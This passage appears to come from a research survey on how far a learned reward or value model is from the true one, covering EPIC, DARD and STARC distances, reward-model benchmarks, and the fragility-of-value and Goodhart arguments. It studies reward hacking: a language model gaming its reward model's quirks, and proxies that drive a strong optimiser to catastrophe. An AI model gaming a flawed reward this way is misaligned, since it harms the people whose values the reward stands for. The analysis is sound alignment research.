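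Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths. They can still call a value model wrong, because it can misrepresent what people choose, say or would endorse on reflection. Realists and anti-realists would also have to start from much the same evidence, which is human judgements. They would disagree most clearly if everyone came to the same view after ideal reflection. An anti-realist who takes reflection as the standard would then consider the question settled, while a realist would say that everyone might still be wrong. Realists can point out that whole societies have agreed on terrible things. Anti-realists can answer that people discovered those mistakes by thinking further, which is what their standard requires.

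### Distance to a set of acceptable functions

Several of these candidates may not determine a single value function. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and may still be unable to after the law salary rises slightly. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, the raise would make law better. We can represent incomplete preferences like this person's by a set of value functions, and count one option as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher. A set can also represent people who disagree, or one person whose values have no exact weights.

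We can measure how wrong a model is in at least two ways. Suppose Anna and Ben want to walk together. Anna gives scenery a weight of 0.2 and an easy path a weight of 0.8, while Ben does the reverse.

| Route planner's weight on scenery | Distance to the nearest | Distance to the farthest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The compromise of 0.5 is the worst of the three if we measure distance to the nearest function, even though 0.9 is more extreme than either function's value. If we measure distance to the farthest function, 0.5 is the best.

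Distance to the nearest function suits a case where any function in the set would be fully acceptable by itself. Distance to the farthest suits a case where every function has a claim, or where only one is right and we want a guarantee without knowing which. Enlarging the set can never increase the distance to the nearest function or reduce the distance to the farthest. A vaguer target can therefore make every model look better or worse, depending on the measure. Hilpinen used the same two distances for a vague statement and a definite truth, whereas here the model is definite and the target is vague. (We draw this parallel ourselves.)

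A learner may also produce a set of functions. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out that this distance doesn't compare corresponding members. If a planner swaps Anna's and Ben's weights, the Hausdorff distance between its set and the true set is zero, although it is wrong about both people.

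### Different but acceptable outcomes

In 2019 Armstrong argued in *very different very adequate outcomes* that the set of acceptable value functions may be wide. Let $U_p$ measure how far an outcome satisfies our preferences and $U_h$ how much pleasure we get, and suppose an AI maximises

$$U(q) = q\,U_p + (1-q)\,U_h$$

With $q$ at 5%, people would be happy, and would get what they prefer unless it made them unhappy. With $q$ at 95%, they would get nearly anything they preferred unless it made them very miserable. These could be very different worlds over the whole future, but Armstrong considers both acceptable and far better than maximising a random function. Only values of $q$ near 0 or 1 risk disaster, because people might be happy but have no influence if $q$ is near 0, or get what they prefer but be miserable if it is near 1.

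The researcher Wei Dai objected that this was too vague. If a $q$ close enough to 0 is a disaster, why isn't 5% close enough? Suppose that lowering $q$ from 1 to 5% halves $U_p$, and $U_p$ is the correct function. The loss would then be as bad as a 50% risk of an existential catastrophe.

Armstrong answered that human values are "underdefined", so $q$ has no true value. Losing something they value also bothers people much more than a gain pleases them, so every preference should have some weight. Armstrong admitted that the argument was still imprecise.

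Suppose the AI divides a fixed amount of resources between preferences and pleasure, and $q$ is 5%.

| How value grows with resources | Share spent on preferences | $U_p$ as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0 | 0 |
| As the square root | 0.3% | 5% |
| In proportion, until a tenth of the resources gives full value | At least 10% | 100% |

A weight of 5% therefore protects preferences only if a small share of the resources can largely satisfy them. Armstrong suggested that a smooth version of the minimum of the two might work better than a weighted sum. It would favour whichever scored lower, which would avoid the zero in the first row.

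The dispute is also about which distance to use. If every $q$ from 5% to 95% is fully acceptable, the right measure is distance to the nearest acceptable function, and all these models are perfect. Wei Dai objects that one function might be correct, in which case a model inside the range can still lead to very bad outcomes. Saying that values are underdefined answers this objection only for someone who is sure that they are.

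### Expected closeness to the target

Niiniluoto's formula for expected truthlikeness is one way to handle that uncertainty. Applied here, it would average a model's closeness to each candidate value function, weighted by that candidate's probability.

Behaviour alone cannot supply the probabilities. If we start out 90% confident that the chess player wants to win, no number of games will change this, because the opposite explanation predicts exactly the same moves. More evidence therefore improves our estimates only if the candidates predict different evidence. Scoring rules also need an outcome we can observe. We can score a forecaster's credence in rain by waiting a day, but no event reveals the correct value function, so at best we can score credences about what people will later choose or say.

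If values are indeterminate, the probabilities also have nothing to describe, because no single candidate is the correct one. We can keep the formula by treating the probabilities as weights for how much each candidate should count, but choosing the weights is then a value judgement.

Finally, the formula needs a measure of closeness between two value functions. The numerical difference between them is not enough, because doubling the walker's values from 10, 8 and 0 to 20, 16 and 0 makes that difference large but doesn't change any of its choices.

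## Distances between reward functions

A useful distance between value functions should count every change that affects a choice and ignore the rest. Researchers have developed several such distances for reward functions.

### Rescaling and shaping

Suppose an agent moves between three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can go to any room or stay where it is. The reward is 0 for a step that ends in A, 1 for B and 2 for C. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, the best policy is to go to C and stay there, which gives a discounted return of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4.

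The table compares this true reward function with five others. The gap is the largest difference from the true reward on any single step.

| Reward function | Ending in A | Ending in B | Ending in C | Gap | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Stay in C |
| Tripled | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 | Stay in C |
| Shaped | 0, or 4 from C | 1, or 5 from C | 0, or 4 from C | 4 | Stay in C |
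| B and C swapped | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stay in B |
| A and B swapped | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Stay in C |
| Reversed and shrunk | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 2.2 | Stay in A |

If we measure distance by subtracting one function's rewards from the other's, the reversed function is closer to the true one than the tripled function is, even though reversing the rewards sends the agent to the worst room and tripling them doesn't change what it does.

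The shaped function looks even stranger, because every step pays more for ending in B than for ending in C. It comes from *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, called its potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is −4 for room C and 0 for the others. The reward for entering C is therefore 2 lower than before, and the reward for each step that starts in C is 4 higher. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, because the potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. Every policy's total from a given start changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same order.

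Another change to the reward matters only when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a revolving door leads to B or C with equal probability, with a reward of 1 for B and 2 for C. Changing the rewards to 3 for B and 0 for C keeps the average at 1.5, so every policy's expected return stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It also allows any reward for steps that cannot happen.

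They put two reward functions in the same equivalence class if both have the same consequences. The classes depend on which consequences matter. Swapping A and B is harmless here if only the best policy matters, because the agent still goes to C. The swap is an error if the order of all policies matters, because it ranks staying in A above staying in B. Skalse and Abate later proved that two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other.

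The classes also show what a learner can find out from different kinds of data. Error-free comparisons between paths reveal only their order. Noisy comparisons can reveal more if people's mistakes follow a known formula, such as the Bradley-Terry model, because the frequency of mistakes then shows how much better one path is than the other. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function doesn't affect which policy is best in the same environment.

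The ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. A learner that knows only the revolving door's average might assign 3 to B and 0 to C. If someone later repairs the door so that it always leads to C, the learner values it at 0 instead of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data don't rule out S′-redistribution, the learned average reward can be anything for every action whose effects have changed.

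### EPIC

In 2020, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores rescaling and shaping, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward function by a standard member of its class, its *canonical form*:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbf{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

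The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for a step from $s'$ and subtracts the average for a step from $s$. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and the subtracted average, so the effects cancel. The last term removes any constant.

For the true function, the average reward from every room is 1. The canonical reward for going to B is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. It is −1 for going to A and 1 for going to C. For the shaped function, the average reward is 1/3 from A or B, 13/3 from C and 5/3 overall. The canonical reward for going from A to C is then 0 + 0.5 × 13/3 − 1/3 − 0.5 × 5/3 = 1, the same as for the true function. The other eight steps also match.

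EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of steps, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation does not depend on scale, so tripling the rewards does not change the distance. Swapping B and C gives canonical rewards of −1, 1 and 0. Their correlation with −1, 0 and 1 is 0.5, and the distance is also 0.5.

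| Reward function | EPIC distance from truth | Regret, all rooms open | Regret, C closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled or shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C swapped | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B swapped | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed and shrunk | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two swaps get the same distance although each does harm in only one of the two buildings. Gleave and colleagues intended this. The usual way to test a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy does, and that test would not detect the swap of A and B until room C closed.

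They prove that the regret of acting on $R_2$ when $R_1$ is true is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$ is the largest factor by which a policy that is optimal for either function takes some step more often than that step appears in the coverage distribution. An agent that stays in C takes one step all the time. With nine possible steps covered equally, $K$ is 9. For either swap, the bound then allows a regret of more than 180, when no policy in this world can lose more than 4. The guarantee is useful mainly because it shrinks to zero along with the distance, in any environment where $K$ stays finite.

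The experiments show that coverage matters a great deal. In one, an agent must steer a ball around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by four methods, measured their distance from the true reward, and trained policies on them. They also built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a false goal, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

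| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
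| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned functions, the EPIC distance separates good from bad under any coverage, even after the wall moves. But with random or expert steps alone, EPIC ranks Mirage among the best functions, though it is one of the worst. Neither policy goes near the false goal, so the distance doesn't reflect the error, but an agent trained on Mirage spends its time there. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, which helps only if someone can guess where a badly trained agent would go.

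### Steps that cannot happen

EPIC's canonical form draws the starting and ending states independently, so it averages over steps that no agent could take, such as a household robot teleporting across the room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward function was not trained on such steps and may assign them arbitrary values. Those values then enter the canonical form of every realistic step.

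Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the correlation and draws the random states from a model of what can actually follow:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbf{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\bigr]$$

$S'$ is a possible successor of $s$, and $S''$ is a possible successor of $s'$. The step from $S'$ to $S''$ in the last term may be impossible, but it is a much smaller jump than one between arbitrary states.

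Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in a game about avoiding bouncing balls and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They computed the distances below from steps in which the agent acted at random.

| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
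| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to shaped rewards | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, DARD ranks the two learned functions correctly and EPIC does not. The size of the DARD distance is less informative than the ranking, since it rises only from 0.05 to 0.06 while the return falls by more than half. The bouncing-balls results also show a limit of any distance that ignores shaping. The shaped function is at distance zero from the true one, yet agents trained on it did better than agents trained on the true one, because shaping can make a good policy easier to find.

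DARD is less robust than EPIC to changes in the environment, because it assumes that the possible transitions between states stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found it sensitive to noise where nearby transitions all have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny increments and its reward is its distance from a goal.

### STARC

The next proposal, *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), starts from the regret that a distance should track. It defines a family of distances, each computed in three steps.

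1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each function by a standard member of its class under both shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. *Measure.* Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

One way to canonicalise uses the value $V^\pi$ of some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbf{E}_{S'}\bigl[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\bigr]$$

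$S'$ is the state that actually follows action $a$ in state $s$, so impossible moves drop out. With all three rooms open, moving at random is worth 2 from any room, and going to B gets 1 − 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, as under EPIC. With Euclidean distance for the last two steps, each swap is at distance 1 from the true reward function, and the reversed function is at distance 2, the maximum. If room C closes, the distance falls to 0 for swapping B and C and rises to 2 for swapping A and B, which agrees with the regret in each case. EPIC, computed over all three rooms, stays at 0.5 for both.

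The theory concerns the regret from any change of policy that is no worse under the model. This is stricter than the loss from following the model's best policy. If the model swaps A and B, staying in A and splitting every step evenly between B and C are both worth 1 a step in the model, but their true values are 0 and 1.5. Switching from the split to A loses 3 in total, which is 75% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The worst case for swapping B and C is also 75%, so it makes sense for the two swaps to be equally far from the truth when every room is open.

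Call this share $r$. A distance $d$ is *sound* if, for some constant $U$, the worst-case $r$ is at most $U \cdot d$, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is *complete* if, for some positive constant $L$, the worst-case $r$ is at least $L \cdot d$, so a large distance guarantees that some change of policy causes a large loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties.

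Any two distances with both properties agree up to constants. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two of them, then

$$L_1\, d_1 \;\leq\; r \;\leq\; U_2\, d_2$$

so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$, and the same argument works in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC in any substantial way. This is true in the sense that the distances go to zero together. But the constants can be large, and two STARC distances can disagree about which of two models is closer to the truth.

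They argue that EPIC lacks both guarantees. It limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, not to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, two functions might both give a reward of a million for teleporting, which the agent can't do, and differ on everything it can do. If the coverage distribution includes all pairs of states, their EPIC distance is almost zero, but the limit on regret is proportional to a million and therefore too loose to be useful. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two functions that order policies identically in every environment.

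A counterexample proves that DARD isn't always complete. In it, the agent goes round three states in a fixed loop whatever it does, every possible step has reward 0, and the two reward functions differ only on impossible steps. All policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance is positive. This doesn't show that DARD is unsound, but nobody has proved a limit on regret for it.

In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions using 223 measures. They defined regret as the loss, under one reward function, from following the best policy for the other.

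| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean distance | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |
| EPIC's canonical form with distances based on the largest gap | 0.052 |

The gain over EPIC is moderate, and the last row shows that a bad choice in the later steps can ruin the result.

The distance is harder to estimate in a large world. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version, which should be at distance 0, and with the exact negative of the true reward, which should be at distance 2. The estimates were 0.90 and 1.71. A reward function with a second, less valuable target had an estimated distance of 1.26, and a random one 1.38. The estimates are in the right order, which Skalse and colleagues consider enough for ranking reward functions. But they are too inaccurate to use in the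 regret bound, since a perfect model would appear almost halfway to the worst possible one.

### What the calculation requires

STARC can be computed by trying actions, observing what follows, and estimating the value of one fixed policy, without a full description of how the world works. DARD needs a model that predicts next states, although a learned one worked nearly as well in most of Wulfe and colleagues' tests. EPIC needs only a coverage distribution.

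All three distances require the true reward function, or at least its value on many steps. Researchers have this function in simulations because they wrote it. For human preferences, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in on a large set of human data and measuring other models against it. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, a model's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the truth. Researchers still need to find an upper limit for that second distance.

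### Grading reward models by their choices

Developers of language models usually grade a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of cases in which it prefers the same reply as a person. Measuring accuracy requires labelled replies but not the true reward function. Accuracy also has equivalence classes, but they are too large, because any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves accuracy the same.

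In the three-room example, a model that assigns rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 to A, B and C has 100% accuracy on comparisons between rooms, because it puts them in the correct order. Suppose the agent must then choose between B and a door that leads to C nine times in ten and to A otherwise. The door's true average reward is 1.8, and B's true reward is 1. The model assigns 1.8 to the door and 1.9 to B, so the agent chooses B. The model's EPIC distance from the true reward function is 0.24.

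Whether such errors matter in practice depends on how developers use the reward model. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes several replies and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead use the scores to train the language model, which gradually produces more of what scores well.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling, the correlation between benchmark score and results on other tests was 0.87.

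Malik and colleagues ran RLHF training with 17 reward models. The language model, from the Tulu series, began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by another method. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from Llama Instruct, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. Both series descend from Llama base models, so a reward model can be a poor match even for a closely related language model. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

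### Why accurate reward models can teach badly

One explanation is that a reward model may rank replies correctly but give nearly equal scores to all the replies the language model is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of those scores the *reward variance*. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the minimum time tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The variance also depends on which replies the language model is likely to write, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor one for another.

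To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six other reward models. Five of the six had learned from different mixtures of replies. The sixth ranked all replies in the true order but with smaller differences between their scores.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
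|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own replies | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' replies | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy does harm, since they come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They also describe only the first pass through the training data. With longer training, inaccurate reward models can make the true reward level off sooner or fall. In a separate test of publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance one raised that model's own scores the most but did not give the best true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

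Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and prove that some errors speed up learning. In the simplest version of their analysis, a reply $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and reward $r(y)$ gains ground at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the current average reward. Suppose a language model gives a poor reply 60% of the time, a mediocre one 35% and an excellent one 5%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.225. The mediocre reply gains at a rate of 0.096 and the excellent one at only 0.039, so training at first favours mediocrity. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply 0, the average falls to 0.05, the mediocre reply loses ground and the excellent one gains at 0.048.

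Shang and colleagues used this analysis to weight ranking errors by the harm they do in training. Across several families of language models, the weighted accuracy usually predicted RLHF results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

A reward model can also choose the right reply for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. Two had almost the same accuracy on RewardBench 2, 88.5% and 87.9%. A language model trained with the more accurate one collapsed, although its reward kept rising, while one trained with the other kept improving. When the more accurate reward model chose correctly, its explanation missed the real reason 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the other. For example, it praised a reply's bullet points when the reply was better because it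 was kinder.

This explanation is plausible because a language model can learn to add bullet points to anything. But two reward models can differ in many ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that bad reasons caused the collapse. The "real" reasons and the judgments also both came from another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the results may favour reward models whose reasoning resembles its own.

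Reward models that grade individual steps of reasoning show the same mismatch. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one that scored only moderately on correctness but ranked first on four of six tasks when it guided a model's answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores are more closely linked to later results than those of other benchmarks. Accuracy can thus predict results better if the test resembles the use, but no accuracy figure describes a reward model independently of the system it will train. EPIC, DARD and STARC don't solve this problem either, because none of them measures how quickly training will find a good policy.

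### Which differences count

Distances between reward functions have an advantage over distances between theories because reward functions share a use, which is to choose policies. This comparison is an inference from the definitions and doesn't come from a source. Miller showed that redescribing the facts can reverse which of two false theories is closer to the truth. Logic can establish whether two theories are equivalent, but it doesn't measure how much they differ if they aren't. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and the worst-case regret measures how much a difference between them matters. Neither the ranking nor the regret depends on the words or numbers used to describe the rewards.

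However, the distance is suited only to that use. For example, the classes group together reward functions that differ only in scale, which is right for one agent's reward function but wrong if someone plans to add together several people's values.

The distance also still depends partly on how the environment is described, because regret determines it only up to constants. Suppose a new floor plan divides room C into two rooms that each give a reward of 2. The agent can earn exactly what it could before, and the worst-case regret for each swap is still 75%. But C now counts twice in the averages, so the EPIC distance, which was 0.50 for both swaps, rises to 0.54 for swapping B and C and falls to 0.43 for swapping A and B. The Euclidean version of STARC changes in the same proportion.

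## When a nearly correct value model gives nearly the best outcome

The regret guarantees for EPIC and STARC don't settle how close a value model must be to the truth to be good enough. AI safety researchers have argued since 2009 about how much would be lost if a powerful system optimised values that were only slightly wrong.

### The fragility dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, so that a future lacking even one component of what people value may contain "almost nothing of worth". Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's examples in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. A system whose model of human values omitted only boredom might replay a single excellent experience for ever. If the model instead omitted the value of contact with reality, the system might put everyone in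 machines that simulate a good life, and if it omitted the value of consciousness, the system might build a flourishing civilisation that nobody experiences.

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, objects that these are very specific ways of being slightly wrong, because each example deletes a whole component. It doesn't follow that a system would ruin the future if it gave boredom a little too much or too little weight. But Yudkowsky sometimes made the broader claim, writing that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly.

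The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it). Two value functions may agree about ordinary outcomes but disagree in the much larger space that strong optimisation searches, so the best outcome by one may be no better than a random outcome by the other. Carlsmith notes that this is not conclusive, since someone would have to show when and why the functions stop agreeing.

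The argument applies however small the difference between the two functions is, so it also applies to differences between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or with simulated lives, and by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. People's values might converge if everyone reflected for long enough, but that is a separate empirical claim that would need its own defence. Carlsmith thinks that many people, given complete control, would do far better than a system with alien goals.

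*Formalizing the fragility of values* gives examples of small changes to a value function that have large and small effects. Putting a minus sign in front of the function is a one-bit change, and it makes the optimiser search for the worst possible outcome. But if the function is shaped like a smooth bowl, a slight change in its parameters moves the best point only slightly. The two examples measure the size of a change differently. The minus sign is a small change to the program's text, but the resulting function is as far from the original as EPIC allows.

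### A limit on the largest error

Suppose a proxy $\tilde u$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value function $u$ for every possible outcome. Let $x^*$ be the outcome that is truly best and $\hat x$ the one that the proxy ranks highest. Then

$$u(\hat x) \;\geq\; \tilde u(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; \tilde u(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\geq\; u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy value than $\hat x$. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$, and it can lose nearly that much. For example, if plan A is worth 0.80 and plan B 0.61, but their proxy values are 0.70 and 0.71, both errors are 0.10 and the optimiser picks B, losing 0.19.

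This bound holds however strong the optimiser is and however many outcomes it can choose from. (If $\varepsilon$ instead limits the per-step reward error, the errors add up as in the simulation lemma, and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.) A proxy can therefore cause a disaster only if it is badly wrong about at least one outcome. Some critics of the fragility argument conclude that the problem is generalisation, not approximation. A proxy may fit familiar outcomes but fail on those that only a powerful optimiser would reach.

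Yudkowsky's examples fit this description. A value function without boredom may agree with ours about nearly every day anyone has lived, but it ranks a future that endlessly replays one experience near the top, while we rank it near the bottom. Yudkowsky and Grace can both be right, because leaving out boredom can be ruinous even if many other small changes are harmless.

The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that the proxy scores the best outcome no more than $\varepsilon$ too low and its own top-scoring outcome no more than $\varepsilon$ too high. Errors on other outcomes don't affect the result. A value model can wrongly give low scores to 999 of 1,000 excellent futures without doing harm if it scores the last one correctly, but wrongly giving a high score to a single terrible future can be disastrous.

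### A small average error

Developers cannot check every outcome, so they usually know only the average error on a sample. The maximum error can be large even when the average is small. For example, a million outcomes might have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and a proxy might value all of them correctly except the worst, which it values at 1. The proxy's average error is one millionth, but an optimiser that maximises the proxy picks the worst outcome.

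Random testing is unlikely to reveal the mistake. Checking 1,000 outcomes gives a 0.1% chance of finding it, and checking 100,000 gives a chance of about 10%. The optimiser finds it because it searches for outcomes with high proxy values, and the misjudged outcome has the highest.

How much damage the mistake does depends on how hard the system optimises. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an *optimiser* as a rule that takes a value function $g$, an initial distribution $p$ over states of the world and an optimising power $k$, and returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions:

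- With $k = 0$, the distribution stays the same.
- Raising $k$ never lowers the expected value of $g$.
- As $k$ grows without limit, the probability of states with nearly the highest value of $g$ approaches 1.
- The expected value of $g$ approaches its highest value.

The last two conditions are equivalent when values have upper and lower limits, as they do in all the paper's theorems. One rule that qualifies is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies each state's probability by $e^{k g(x)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies it to the million outcomes, starting from equal probabilities.

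| Optimising power $k$ | Chance of the misjudged outcome | Expected proxy value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 70 | 6% | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Up to a power of about 50, optimising the proxy is almost as good as optimising the true values. Beyond that, the proxy value keeps rising while the true value collapses. An operator who stopped at 50 would lose little here, but couldn't tell from the proxy value alone that 50 was the place to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies how optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point makes the true result worse, and proposes a way to measure the size of the effect.

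### When a catastrophic proxy exists

Cross and colleagues ask whether a developer could rule out such proxies by testing. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function $g$ satisfies some condition for similarity to the human value function $f$, and then let it optimise the world. They call $g$ *catastrophic* if the expected value of $f$ falls to its lowest possible level as optimising power grows. More generally, $g$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic* if the expected value of $f$ ends up at or below some level $\eta$ that is less than the best achievable. Both definitions require this to happen for every optimiser and every initial distribution that gives each state a positive probability.

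Their simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of states, $|X|$, and values from 0 to 1. The similarity condition is that $g$ and $f$ differ on at most a share $\beta$ of the states. If humans consider no state perfect, meaning that none has a value of 1, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if

$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{|X|}$$

The proof has two cases. If $\beta < 1/|X|$, even one disagreement is too many, so $g$ must equal $f$. If $\beta \ge 1/|X|$, the proxy $g$ can match $f$ everywhere except in the worst state and give that state a value of 1. That state is then the only maximum of $g$, so every optimiser ends up there.

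Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Each train can go straight or turn. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| Switches | Human value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

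The proxy is right about three states out of four, so it satisfies a condition that allows errors on a quarter of the states. Each extra switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, and the condition would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

If humans do consider some states perfect, the requirement is less strict. Let $m$ be the number of states with a value of 1. Provided that $f$ takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if $\beta \geq (m+1)/|X|$. Values can't exceed 1, so to rank the worst state above the perfect ones, a proxy must also lower the values of all $m$ perfect states.

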